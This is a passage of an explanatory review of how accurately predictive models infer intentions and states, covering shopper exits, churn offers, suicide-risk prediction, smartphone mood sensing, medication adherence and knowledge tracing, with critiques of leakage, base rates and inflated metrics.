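Hatt and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Detecting User Exits from Online Behavior*, tried to predict when a shopper was about to leave without buying. They changed the basic HMM so that the chance of staying in a state could depend on how long the shopper had already been in it. After d pages in a state, the probability of staying for at least one more is

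P(stay) = (1 − θ)^((d+1)^c − d^c)

When c is 1, the probability of leaving a state is 1 − θ however long the shopper has been there, as in an ordinary HMM. When c is below 1, the shopper becomes less likely to leave the longer they stay, and when c is above 1, more likely.

The data came from 400 visits in July 2019 to Digitec Galaxus, Switzerland's largest online retailer. Hatt and Feuerriegel fitted the models to the first three quarters of the visits and tested them on the last quarter. They set each model's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 30% of the cases where the shopper stayed. At that rate, flagging pages at random would catch 30% of the exits.

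| Model | AUC | Exits caught |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.58 | 50% |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 0.66 | 50% |
| Two-state HMM of the 2004 type | 0.64 | 40% |
| LSTM (a neural network that processes pages in order) | 0.68 | 58% |
| Latent-state model in continuous time | 0.69 | 58% |
| Duration-dependent HMM | 0.72 | 58% |

The headline result is that the new model caught 18 more of every 100 exits than the older HMM. The older HMM was easy to beat at this threshold, since even logistic regression, which just adds up weighted features of the visit, caught more exits. The LSTM came within one percentage point of the new model. Hatt and Feuerriegel prefer their model partly because marketers can interpret its states. That is a fair reason, but the states hardly improved the predictions on this measure.

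The test was also small. The published rates for the two HMMs correspond to 45 and 31 exits out of 77, so the 18-point difference comes from about 14 shoppers. The paper gives an interval of 57% to 59% for the new model, which is too narrow to account for chance in which visits were tested. Ordinary 95% intervals are about 47% to 69% for the new model and 29% to 51% for the old one. The new model may well be better, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

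False alarms would be a problem in practice. Visits averaged about ten pages, so 100 visits contain roughly 900 pages where the visitor doesn't leave. Wrongly flagging 30% of those would produce about 270 false alarms alongside the 45 correct warnings, so about one warning in seven would be right.

Hatt and Feuerriegel call their three states goal-directed, "sticky" browsing and "non-sticky" browsing. They connect sticky browsing with "flow", a state of absorption in which people lose track of time. The data don't include shoppers' own reports of absorption, and the estimates support the idea only weakly. For sticky browsing, c was 1.02 (95% interval 0.89 to 1.20), so an ordinary HMM state would describe its duration about as well. Sticky spells were long, averaging six pages, but there is no sign that shoppers became more absorbed as they went on. Non-sticky browsing was the only state whose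 interval excluded 1, and it did so narrowly (1.01 to 1.86). Duration may still have helped the predictions, because in the model it can also affect which state comes next.

A shopper in the non-sticky browsing state had a 66% probability of leaving, so "about to leave" would be an equally good name for the state. She might be bored, or she might have found out what she wanted to know.

### How future information gets into a test

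A fair test of prediction gives the model only information that would have been available at the time. Researchers call it leakage when later information gets into the model's inputs. This can easily happen by accident because researchers usually work with logs of finished visits.

The shopper who looked at the lamp and its delivery charge left a log of five events. A researcher might add a column for how far through the visit each event came, from 20% for the first to 100% for the last. It is easy to miss that a value of 100% reveals that she is about to leave. Nobody can calculate these percentages while she is still on the site, because the total number of events isn't known yet.

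*A Leakage-Audited Prefix-Only Protocol for Session-Based Consumer Navigation Prediction* (Alzghoul, Baklizi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much difference such columns make. It uses 165,474 clicks from 24,026 visits to an online clothing shop in 2008. After each click, the models predicted which of four product categories the visitor would open next, or whether she would leave. The researchers trained the models on clicks from April to June and tested them on clicks from July and August.

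Alzghoul and colleagues ran the same model with and without three leaked columns: the total length of the visit, a marker for the last click, and the position of each click as a share of the total. With the leaked columns, the model detected every exit and raised no false alarms. Without them, it detected 8% of exits, and 32% of its exit warnings were right. The leaked columns raised overall accuracy only from 70% to 84%, a gain that a reader could easily mistake for the result of a better model. The researchers therefore recommend treating near-perfect exit prediction as a warning sign.

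In their audit, for every click, the researcher deletes everything that happened afterwards and recalculates each column. If any value changes, the column depends on later events, and the researcher removes it. The researcher would therefore remove the total number of pages viewed but keep the number viewed so far.

With the leaked columns gone, the history of the visit added surprisingly little. The main score was macro-F1. For each possible outcome, F1 combines positive predictive value (PPV) and sensitivity:

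F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity ÷ (PPV + sensitivity)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each outcome, so rare outcomes count as much as common ones. A random forest scored about 0.616 using only the current click and its place in the sequence. Adding features of the visit so far, such as the previous category and the number of earlier clicks on the same product, raised this by an average of 0.0016. Switching to boosted trees, which learn by correcting earlier trees' errors, raised it by 0.0157. The model with the highest overall accuracy, 70.2%, was a table of how often visitors in each category moved to each other category or left.

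The figure of 0.0016 probably understates the value of the history, because F1 depends only on the model's top guess at each click, and that guess is seldom that the visitor will leave. The same features did more to improve the ranking of clicks by how likely the visitor was to leave. Average precision for exits, which measures how near the top of that ranking the real exits come, rose from 0.200 to 0.237, where chance would give about 0.142. Some of the history features also made others less effective. Counts of repeated visits to the same product or category raised macro-F1 by 0.0074 when the researchers added them without the other history features. Alzghoul and colleagues did not make that version their main result, because choosing it after seeing the test scores would also have been a kind of cheating.

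These results don't refute Montgomery and colleagues, who found that memory was crucial. Clothes shoppers mostly stay in the same category from one click to the next, so most of what the models had to predict can be inferred from the current category. The clothing data also lack purchases, baskets and the time spent on each page. Timing in particular might have helped the models predict exits. Even with better records, some exits would stay unpredictable, because an interruption such as a doorbell leaves no trace in the earlier clicks. Alzghoul and colleagues also did not test transformers, which might learn more from the sequence of clicks.

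Hatt and Feuerriegel guarded against leakage by recalculating their inputs at every page and testing on later visits. But they excluded visits with fewer than three pages or more than fifty, so their results don't cover people who leave almost at once. A shop can't apply that filter to a visitor who has just arrived.

### Whom does an offer help?

Shops want to act on these predictions. Hatt and Feuerriegel simulated a shop that responded to each exit warning by showing a page of curated content. They assumed that the page had a 10%, 50% or 100% chance of putting the shopper into the goal-directed state. When the page worked equally well in every state, using their model raised the simulated purchase rate by 5.5%, 10.5% or 47%, respectively. These gains depend on the assumed chances, since the shop never tried the page on real visitors. At the 10% setting, using the older HMM lowered the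 purchase rate by 1.6%, because false alarms interrupted simulated shoppers who would otherwise have bought.

Many companies use a similar approach to keep customers. They estimate each customer's risk of leaving and make offers to those with the highest risk. Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, tested this practice in field experiments and found that the customers most likely to leave were not the ones whom a retention offer helped most. She argues that companies should choose customers by "lift", the amount by which an offer reduces the chance of leaving:

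lift = P(leaves without the offer) − P(leaves with the offer)

Suppose 1,000 of a phone company's customers have a 60% risk of leaving, mostly because they have already chosen a rival. Another 1,000 are mildly annoyed about the price and have a 20% risk. If an offer cut the risk to 58% in the first group and 10% in the second, it would keep 20 extra customers in the first group and 100 in the second. A company that predicted risk perfectly and targeted the customers at highest risk would spend its whole budget on the first group, where the offer keeps fewer people.

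Lift is harder to estimate than risk because the company can see from its records whether a customer left, but not what she would have done if it had treated her differently. To estimate lift reliably, the company usually has to withhold the offer from a random group and compare them with customers who received it. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* extends the idea by ranking customers by how much money an offer would bring in after its cost. In two field experiments in the paper, this ranking led to significantly more profitable campaigns than competing models did.

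An offer can also drive customers away. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* (Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, 2016) studied a campaign that encouraged customers to switch to the plan that would cost them least. Over the next three months, 10% of the customers who received a recommendation left, compared with 6% of those who received none. In MediaPost's *Customer Retention Efforts Can Backfire*, Ascarza says the campaign's calls disrupted customers' inertia. Customers who had not been thinking about their provider may have started to compare it with others.

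If that explanation is right, many of these customers had never decided to stay. A model could correctly predict that they would stay, and the company could still be wrong to take this as a sign of satisfaction. The prediction also held only as long as the company left them alone.

### Treatment effects by hidden state

An HMM can help researchers estimate lift if they combine it with a randomised experiment. Lan and colleagues did this at Netflix, where they compared three versions of a new recommendation system with a control in about 24 million users. They fitted their five-state HMM to data from 10% of the users over the 180 days before the experiment, then estimated the effect of each version in each state among the other 90%.

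The outcome measured how many days people were active. Users in the two most engaged states, who were mostly continuing series or watching a broad mix, became significantly more active under all three versions. Evidence of benefit was limited for users who were mostly inactive, had low activity or often rewatched things. The new system may still have affected them, since a real effect can be too small or too uncertain to detect.

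In their account of moods, the researchers expected that people working through a long series, like people rewatching old favourites, would probably keep watching regardless of what Netflix recommended. The rewatchers fit that expectation, but people continuing a series were among those who clearly benefited from the new system. Perhaps it made the next episode easier to find, or perhaps these users were on Netflix often enough for any improvement to show. Grouping users by recent activity might have shown much the same pattern without any hidden states.

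The method assumes that a user's history doesn't matter once their state is known. That would be wrong here if, for example, someone who had been rewatching for two days responded differently from someone who had been rewatching for two months. Lan and colleagues show how to relax the assumption by letting the effect vary with a simple summary of past behaviour, such as the user's usual level of activity. This requires more from the data, because the probabilities of the hidden states must then vary enough among users with the same usual level.

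## How accurately have models read patients?

Misjudging intentions can do more harm in psychiatry than in retail, where it usually loses a sale or wastes a discount. Missing a patient's intention can lead to a death, and a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary hospital admission. For about fifty years, clinicians have used questionnaires to classify patients as at high or low risk of suicide. The questionnaires predict poorly, and many clinical guidelines discourage their use. Electronic health records have since led researchers to try machine learning.

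### Suicide and self-harm

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or self-harm. The data came mostly from health records, insurance claims and national registers. Most of the models were random forests, boosted trees and similar methods, which predict directly from a patient's records without the hidden states of an HMM. The table gives the pooled results.

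| Outcome | Study design | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Cohort | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Self-harm treated in hospital | Cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 17% |
| Self-harm treated in hospital | Case-control | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 16% |
| Either | Cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 9% |

The AUC of 0.93 is the figure most likely to mislead. In a case-control study, researchers compare people who harmed themselves with a separate group who did not, often in equal numbers. The two groups can be easy to tell apart. Cansel's 2023 study in Turkey, for example, compared emergency patients who had attempted suicide with healthy people. A cohort study follows everyone in a population, such as all the patients of a clinic, which is much closer to how a hospital would use the model. In the cohort studies, the models missed more than half of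 the people who went on to harm themselves or die by suicide.

Even these figures may be too favourable. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias. When a study reported several models, they used the results of the one its researchers considered best.

### What a flag is worth

As with the shop's buyers, the positive predictive values are low mainly because the outcome is rare. The calculation is easiest with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A flag multiplies the odds by a number called the positive likelihood ratio:

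likelihood ratio = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

odds after a flag = odds before × likelihood ratio

The pooled likelihood ratios ranged from 6.5 to 9.9. A ratio of 10, which is slightly generous, means that a flag multiplies the odds of suicide by 10. About 2% of people who leave hospital after treatment for self-harm die by suicide within a year, which gives odds of 0.0204 (0.02 ÷ 0.98). A flag raises those odds to 0.204, a probability of 17% (0.204 ÷ 1.204). In the general population, where about one person in 10,000 dies by suicide in a year, the same flag raises the probability only to 0.1%, or one in 1,000.

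Spittal and colleagues repeated this calculation for several groups, and for models much better than those they found.

| Outcome within a year | Base rate | After a flag with ratio 10 | After a flag with ratio 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 5% | 20% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% | 51% |
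| Self-harm after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41% | 78% |
| Self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% | 91% |

A ratio of 50 is hard to reach, because a model that kept its sensitivity at 45% would have to cut its false alarm rate from 5% of unaffected people to 0.9%. The bottom rows also look better than they would in practice, because a hospital mostly needs to know the risk over the next few days or weeks. About 6.5% of people harm themselves in the year after leaving a psychiatric hospital, but only 2.1% do so in the first four weeks. With a ratio of 20, a flagged patient would have a 58% risk over the year and a 30% risk over the first four weeks.

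A clinician learns very little from a low-risk label. In pooled results, 99% of the people who were not flagged did not die by suicide (the negative predictive value). But only 0.7% of all the people in those studies died by suicide, so assuming that nobody would die by suicide would also be right about 99% of the time. The label lowers the estimated risk from 0.7% to about 0.4%.

The models can still pick out a small group of patients at much higher risk. In one study that Spittal and colleagues cite, the 5% of patients with the highest scores accounted for 48% of the suicides in the following 90 days. Whether that is useful depends on what the hospital does next. A follow-up phone call costs little and does little harm to someone who didn't need it, whereas admission to a ward is expensive and disruptive. The reviewers conclude that the models are too inaccurate either for screening or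 for deciding who gets intensive treatment. They recommend assessing every patient's needs after self-harm, and note that some talking therapies help even when patients aren't first sorted by risk. Ascarza's point about retention offers applies here too, since the patients at highest risk may not be the ones a treatment helps most.

Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*. They identified five models that predicted well in external validation, on data not used to build them, though they also complain that there are too many unvalidated models. The two reviews disagree less than they seem to, because a model can rank patients well and estimate probabilities accurately but still have a low positive predictive value. An accurate estimate of 5% may help a doctor and patient discuss a safety plan, but it is a poor reason to treat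 the patient as someone who intends to die.

### Predicting the act and knowing the intention

Spittal and colleagues excluded studies that predicted only suicidal thoughts and those that relied on patients' own reports of what they had done, so their results concern acts that led to hospital treatment or death. If a model flagged a patient who planned to kill herself but changed her mind when a friend rang, she counts as a false alarm. So does a flagged patient whose doctor saw the danger and treated her in time. Some people who reach hospital after injuring themselves did not mean to die, but a model that flagged them counts as correct.

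Walsh's 2017 study, one of the 53, came closer to testing whether intention can be inferred from records. It compared people who had attempted suicide with people whose records contained a self-injury code for another reason, such as an accidental overdose or self-injury without suicidal intent. The model correctly classified 98% of the people who had attempted suicide, but it also classified 42% of the others as attempts. It classified about 83% of all cases correctly, compared with 63% for calling every case an attempt. The comparison group included injuries of unclear intent, so some of the apparent errors may have been suicide attempts.

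Asking patients seems to work better than searching their records. *Prediction of suicide attempts* compared models built on patients' own answers, on health records and on clinicians' assessments. For attempts in the next six months, the AUC was 0.77 for patients' answers, 0.65 for health records and 0.60 for clinicians' assessments. For the next month, the AUCs were closer, at 0.76, 0.71 and 0.67. Combining the sources raised the six-month AUC only to 0.79. Patients' answers can cover much besides their plans, so the comparison does not isolate intention. Some patients will also hide what they are planning.

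### Mood and movement

Clinicians see most patients too rarely to notice a change in mood as it happens, but a phone can record behaviour all day. Researchers have focused particularly on location, because people with depression often lose energy and interest in things and may go out less.

GPS measures of people's movements are weakly correlated with depressive symptoms. *The Relation Between Passively Collected GPS Mobility Metrics and Depressive Symptoms* (Terhorst, 2024) pooled 19 studies with 2,930 participants. People who travelled further tended to have fewer symptoms, with a correlation of −0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variance. The correlation with symptoms was −0.11 for the number of places people visited and 0.10 for the share of time they spent at home, each accounting for about 1% of the variance. Fifteen of the 19 studies had too few participants to detect a correlation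 of 0.20 reliably. There were also signs of publication bias, which would make the pooled correlations too large.

These correlations compare different people. They show that people who travel less are on average slightly more depressed, but a clinician monitoring one patient needs to know whether she is more depressed in the weeks when she travels less. Only three studies reported correlations within the same person over time, and their results varied too much for Terhorst to combine them.

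Models that combine many phone measures have not done much better in careful tests. *Using Smartphone-Tracked Behavioral Markers to Recognize Depression and Anxiety Symptoms* (Aalbers, Costanzo and colleagues, 2026) tracked the location and app use of 217 Dutch adults, half of whom had symptoms or a recent diagnosis. Of 46 measures, the study's selection method consistently kept only one, the number of longer journeys a person made. Models that used it had a median AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.51 for models that used only demographic details such as age and sex. Some studies report far higher figures. The review *Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction* describes one model with 98% sensitivity and 93% specificity. Small samples and selective publication could produce a few results like that even if the typical model were weak.

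A larger test of day-to-day predictions used data from the BRIGHTEN trial, which tested depression apps on people across the United States. In *The accuracy of passive phone sensors in predicting daily mood*, Pratap, Atkins and colleagues (2019) studied 271 participants with Android phones who rated their mood every day. They trained models on 70% of the participants and tested them on the other 30%. The median R², the share of the variance in mood that a model accounts for, was close to zero. Adding phone data to demographic details and an initial depression score seemed to make the predictions worse.

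The predictions improved when the models also learned from a participant's own first weeks in the trial, but so did those of models that used no phone data. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the models mainly learned each person's usual mood from the extra weeks. *A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning*, by Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026), offers similar evidence. It tested forecasts of which of four symptom levels 215 college students would report a week later. The best model had a macro-F1 of 0.58, and giving neural networks a learned code for each student raised the networks' scores by more than 0.3.

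### One model for each person

If staying at home is a bad sign for one person but a restful weekend for another, a single model for everyone will average the two and show no pattern, so researchers have built a separate model for each person. Pratap and colleagues did this for 93 participants whose mood varied enough for this. The AUC was above 0.5 for 81% of them, compared with about half if the models had been guessing, and above 0.8 for 11 people. However, they split each person's days into training and test sets at random, so models were trained on days that came after some of the days they were tested on.

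Balliu, Douglas and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized mood prediction from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones*, report much better results. For up to 40 weeks, they followed 183 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who were receiving help for depression or anxiety. The students took a depression test scored from 0 to 100, and their phones supplied 1,325 measures of movement, sleep, communication and phone use. Each student's model learned from the first 70% of the record and predicted the last 30%. According to the abstract, predictions up to three weeks ahead had an R² of at least 80%.

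That figure depends heavily on how the researchers filled the gaps between tests. The phones recorded data daily, but the typical student took the test only every ten days, so about one day in ten had a real score. Balliu and colleagues drew a smooth curve through each student's scores and had the models predict the curve.

Smoothing makes the task easier because it removes sudden changes, which are the hardest to predict. The version with the best results allowed each curve between two and four degrees of freedom, a measure of how much it can bend. A curve with two degrees of freedom is a straight line. Every model also received the day of the study as an input, so for some students the model only had to extend a straight line. Many students were improving during treatment, and the day of the study helped to predict mood for 63% of the students whose models worked.

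The test curves also contained some information from the training period. The researchers fitted the training curves to the training scores alone, so later scores could not affect what the models learned, but they fitted the test curves to the whole record. A smooth curve cannot change direction abruptly where the test period begins, so the curve's first few weeks in that period partly reflect the training scores. This would help short-range forecasts most, and these had the highest reported accuracy (84% at one week and 73% at four).

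When Balliu and colleagues instead carried each score forward unchanged until the next test, the overall R² was 37%, compared with 66% for the smoothest curves. The gap is an imperfect measure of inflation, because smoothing can remove some of the random error in test scores and bring the target closer to the student's real state. Carrying a score forward also creates sudden steps that may not match any real change. But smoothing flattens sudden declines, which a clinician would particularly want to be warned about.

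R² has another weakness here, because the researchers pooled predictions from all the students. If one student always scores about 80 and another about 40, a model that predicts those scores every time will have a high pooled R² without ever predicting a change. Differences between students accounted for 42% of the variance in the scores. A baseline that used only a student's past scores and the day of the study had an R² of about 60% on the smoothest curves, and the phone data raised it by 7%.

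The paper also reports that phone data reduced the average percentage error by 66% compared with the same baseline, but that baseline was weak. Its typical error for a student was about 40%, roughly twice that of a single model applied to everyone, perhaps because extending a trend for weeks can produce large errors. Each student's average or latest score would have been a tougher comparison. The personal models also beat the baseline on the actual test scores, without interpolation, so the phone data probably helped. The 80% figure is for forecasts of a smoothed trend and is no reason to expect the same accuracy for a patient's mood on a given day.

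Schreynemackers, Leimhofer and colleagues (2026), in *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data*, avoided both the curves and the random splits. Patients with recurrent depression rated two symptoms every evening for up to a year, on a combined scale from 0 to 20, while a phone and a smartwatch recorded their behaviour. For each of the 11 patients with enough data, the researchers trained a separate model on at least 60 days and tested it on the days that followed. No patient's model met the standard they had set before the analysis, which was an R² of at least 0.30 and an average error below one point.

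An easier test was whether the models did better than using each patient's average from the training period as the prediction. Linear models passed for eight of the 11 patients, and random forests for a slightly different eight. Where linear models passed, they reduced the average error by between 0.05 points, too little for a patient to notice, and 1.23 points. Some of the gain may not have come from the sensors, because the models also used the date and how long the patient had been in the study, so they could track a gradual improvement that the fixed average could not.

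An earlier replication attempt, *Mobile Phone-Based Unobtrusive Ecological Momentary Assessment of Day-to-Day Mood*, had worse results. It followed up a study by LiKamWa and colleagues in which personal models had predicted mood ratings with 93% accuracy. The new personal models were right for 55% to 76% of ratings and did clearly worse than simple benchmark rules. Personal models seem to work for some people, but nobody can yet predict which people. Each model also needs weeks of a patient's data before it can make predictions about that patient.

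### Will the patient keep taking the medicine?

Predictions about medication can look more successful, largely because patients tend to keep taking their medicine the way they did at first. *Early Detection of Poor Adherers to Statins* used pharmacy records to predict which patients would take too little of their cholesterol medicine between the fourth month and the end of the first year. The model had an AUC of 0.80, and 88% of the patients it flagged took too little.

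The model classified 72% of patients correctly, but flagging every patient would have been right 69% of the time. Of every 1,000 patients, 303 left the insurance scheme before the year ended, and 482 of the remaining 697 took too little medication. The model's flags could still help a clinic decide whom to contact first.

The model was poor at predicting which patients would stop taking their tablets until some of them had failed to collect a refill. For patients whose first prescription lasted 30 days or less, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.71 between day 30 and day 31, just when they needed a refill. For patients with longer prescriptions, most of whom had 90 days' supply, it did not rise until after day 90.

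The same pattern appears with CPAP, a treatment for sleep apnoea in which a machine blows air through a mask at night. *Development of an Intelligent Clinical Decision Support System*, a pilot study of 200 patients, predicted which of them would still be using the machine properly after a year. The AUC was 0.71 with information from before treatment and 0.91 when the researchers added how much patients used the machine in the first month. Early use predicts later use very well, but it does not show whether the mask hurts the patient, annoys her husband or seems unnecessary to her.

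Pharmacy records are also an imperfect ground truth, because a patient who collects every prescription but never takes the tablets counts as taking them. Asking patients is imperfect too. In *Effectiveness of a Pharmacist-Led Web-Based Medication Adherence Tool With Patient-Centered Communication*, 34% of the patients flagged by an adherence questionnaire took too little of their medicine, compared with 27% of all patients, so the flag added little. A model trained on patients' answers about what made it hard to take the medicine did better, and 74% of its flags were correct. The researchers tested it on only 102 patients, but the result fits the idea that it is worth asking patients about their reasons.

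### Dropping out and answering prompts

It is easy to detect that a patient has stopped using a treatment app, but the reason is unclear. Pratap and colleagues cite research showing that some patients miss appointments because they are getting worse and others because they have recovered. A clinic that correctly predicts which patients will be absent therefore still doesn't know which of them to worry about.

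Dropout also depends on how the treatment is organised. In the study by Balliu and colleagues, more than a third of the students who received online support stopped taking the depression tests within two weeks. Among students who saw a clinician in person, 1.7% did, although their symptoms were more severe. The clinicians reminded them to complete any tests they had missed. *Real-world behavioral dataset from two fully remote smartphone-based randomized clinical trials* reports that how long people stayed in the BRIGHTEN trials varied with demographic and socioeconomic factors. A model trained on such data might learn to identify people with little spare time, and a clinic might mistake their lack of time for a lack of interest in getting better.

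Apps that offer help during the day face a related problem, because people ignore prompts that arrive at a bad moment. In *PULSE*, Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2026) separated two things that designers often combine, whether people want help with their feelings and whether they are free to take it. They used 4,112 short surveys in which 50 cancer survivors had reported both. A large language model, an AI model trained on large amounts of text, searched each person's phone data, compared their recent behaviour with their usual habits and looked up similar past cases whose outcomes were known. It then predicted their survey answers, with or without a short diary entry they had written at the time.

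The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which guessing scores 0.5. In predicting whether the person was available, the system scored 0.71 without the diary and 0.72 with it. In predicting whether she wanted to change how she felt, it scored 0.65 without the diary and 0.74 with it. It makes sense that her own words helped mainly with the second prediction, since a phone's movements and screen use are probably better evidence of whether someone is busy than of what she wants.

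This test used only surveys that people had completed, but the system is meant for moments when they do not answer. Those moments may differ, for instance if someone feels too low to pick up the phone. Missing data can itself be informative. In the year-long study by Schreynemackers and colleagues, gaps in the recordings contributed noticeably to the linear models' predictions of mood for four of the patients.

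## How accurately have models read students?

Tutoring programs keep a cleaner record than phones or pharmacies do, because they set a question and soon afterwards log whether the answer is right or wrong. Researchers have long used these logs to estimate what a pupil knows. For more than twenty years they have also tried to detect when a pupil is avoiding the work, and they have built similar detectors for boredom and confusion. Only avoiding the work involves an intention, but the models of knowledge came first, and they show unusually clearly that models can predict behaviour about equally well and still give different estimates of what a pupil knows.

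### Estimating what a pupil knows

The standard method is Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), a hidden Markov model in which a pupil either knows a skill or doesn't. *KT Learning Lab 1*, a set of course notes, credits Richard Atkinson with the idea and Albert Corbett and John Anderson with developing it most fully. Corbett and Anderson used it in the 1990s in a program that taught people to code. According to the notes, BKT is still the most widely used method of its kind.

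The model has four parameters for each skill. The values here are invented for a pupil learning to add fractions.

- Initial knowledge is the chance that she knows the skill before the first question (0.40).
- Learning is the chance that she picks it up from one question, if she didn't know it before (0.15).
- Guess is the chance of a right answer from someone who doesn't know the skill (0.20).
- Slip is the chance of a wrong answer from someone who does (0.10).

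Suppose she gets the first question right. The model weighs the two explanations, knowledge and luck:

P(knows | right answer) = 0.40 × 0.90 ÷ (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.20) = 0.75

It then allows for the chance that she learned something from the question, which raises the estimate to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15, or about 0.79. A second right answer raises the estimate to 0.95, the level at which many tutoring programs let a pupil move on. A wrong first answer would have lowered the estimate from 0.40 to 0.22. Only her first attempt at each question counts, and programs usually treat a request for help as a wrong answer.

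Most researchers check these estimates against the student's next answer. A test taken outside the program is a better check, because it is closer to what the teacher cares about. Corbett and Bhatnagar report that knowledge tracing predicted scores on such a test quite accurately in the programming course, but tended to overestimate slightly. They suspected that some students had learned rules that were not quite right, and added a third state to the model to account for this.

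### Do neural networks do better?

Since 2015, researchers have also used neural networks that take in a pupil's whole sequence of answers, across every skill, to predict the next answer. In *When Knowledge-Tracing Rankings Depend on Available History*, Saputra (2026) compared several methods on 41,228 answers from 623 pupils who were not in the training data. The answers came from ASSISTments, an online maths platform.

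| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Average success rate for the skill | 0.62 |
| Bayesian knowledge tracing | 0.67 |
| Logistic regression on past right and wrong answers for the skill | 0.70 |
| The same, plus past answers on other skills | 0.71 |
| Neural network | 0.75 |

The network was clearly more accurate here, but it also had more information, since it received the order of the answers as well as their number. On newer data, Saputra gave a network and a logistic regression the same 20 previous answers and let both use their order. The logistic regression did very slightly better, with an average squared error of 0.1739 compared with the network's 0.1751.

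In *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models*, Zhang, Baker and colleagues (2026) found that most of the networks' advantage comes when pupils start a skill. They calculated the AUC separately for each attempt, using about 390,000 answers from 4,743 ASSISTments pupils.

| Attempt at the skill | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 5th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian knowledge tracing | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
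| Neural network | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) gives every pupil the same initial probability of knowing a skill, so it cannot rank them on their first attempt. A neural network can use their results on other skills. By the eighth attempt, the gap between the two models is 0.02.

Newer networks have improved on the first ones only in some cases. *An Information-Theoretic Evaluation Framework for Benchmark and Model Diagnosis in Knowledge Tracing* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 networks on three datasets. On one, the best had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.77 for the original 2015 design. On another, from ASSISTments, one model reached 0.81, but all the others, old and new, fell between 0.70 and 0.73. In *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026), boosted trees, a simpler method, scored 0.79 and 0.78 on two datasets,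 about as well as published neural models.

A higher AUC doesn't make a model's output a better measure of knowledge. BKT estimates the chance that the pupil knows the skill, while a neural network usually estimates the chance that she will get the next question right. In the fractions example, a pupil who certainly knew the skill would still slip one time in ten, so her chance of a right answer could never exceed 0.90. If a school replaced BKT with a network and kept the old pass mark of 0.95, even pupils who knew the skill might never move on.

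Meng, Zhang and Lin (2026), in *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models*, measured how much this matters. Using records of pupils practising individual skills on ASSISTments, they applied a pass mark of 0.80. Pupils reached it in 89% of cases under BKT and 11% under a neural network. Part of the gap may be due to a poorly fitted BKT model, since its AUC was only 0.57 on data where Saputra's version scored 0.67.

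### Similar predictions, different knowledge

Beck and Chang (2007) raised a more basic problem in *Identifiability*. They gave three sets of BKT parameters that predict the same average success rates but disagree about how many pupils know the skill. All three sets have a learning rate of 0.10 and a slip rate of 0.05. The top two rows of the table show their parameters, and the other rows are derived from them.

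| | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial knowledge | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Guess | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Right answers on the first question | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Right answers on the tenth question | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| Pupils who know the skill by the tenth question | 83% | 75% | 62% |
| Right answers on the second question, among pupils who got the first one right | 95% | 74% | 58% |

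Under set A, more than half the pupils knew the skill when they started. Under set C almost nobody did, and they were guessing well. The averages match because the expected share of right answers on question n is

(1 − slip) − (1 − slip − guess) × (1 − initial knowledge) × (1 − learning)^(n−1)

The guess rate and initial knowledge appear only in the product of the two middle brackets, which is about 0.42 for all three sets. A higher guess rate can therefore make up for lower initial knowledge.

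Doroudi and Brunskill (2017), in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, showed that under mild conditions, enough data on pupils' answers will single out one set of parameters. Beck and Chang had concluded that even large amounts of data couldn't do this. The last row of the table suggests why it can. The three sets give the same predictions for the average pupil, but different predictions for what a pupil who got the first question right will do next, which a tutoring program records.

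Doroudi and Brunskill found that when pupils learn in a way that differs from what Bayesian Knowledge Tracing (BKT) assumes, the best-fitting parameters can contradict the model's intended meaning. Its "know" state might then not represent knowledge at all.

Beck and Chang fitted BKT to records of 360 children using a program that listened to them read aloud, and treated each of 3,532 words as a skill. They fitted one version of the model without prior assumptions about its parameters, and another that favoured values they considered plausible. The two versions predicted almost equally well for new children, with AUCs of 0.614 and 0.620. But the first version implied that a child needs 5,306 encounters with the word "Rome" to master it, while the second implied 16.

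Beck and Chang used evidence other than the children's answers to decide between the two versions. Children should start out knowing common words better than rare ones. Word frequency explained 16% of the variance in initial knowledge in the version with prior beliefs, and 1% in the other.

### Gaming the system

Some pupils try to get past questions without working them out, by clicking through the hints until the program shows the answer or by entering one number after another until one is right. Researchers call this gaming the system. It can mislead knowledge-tracing models, which assume that pupils are trying to answer the questions, because a right answer found this way is weak evidence of what the pupil has learned. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling*, added simulated gaming to real records and found that knowledge-tracing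 models tended to become less accurate, especially when the simulated pupils guessed at random.

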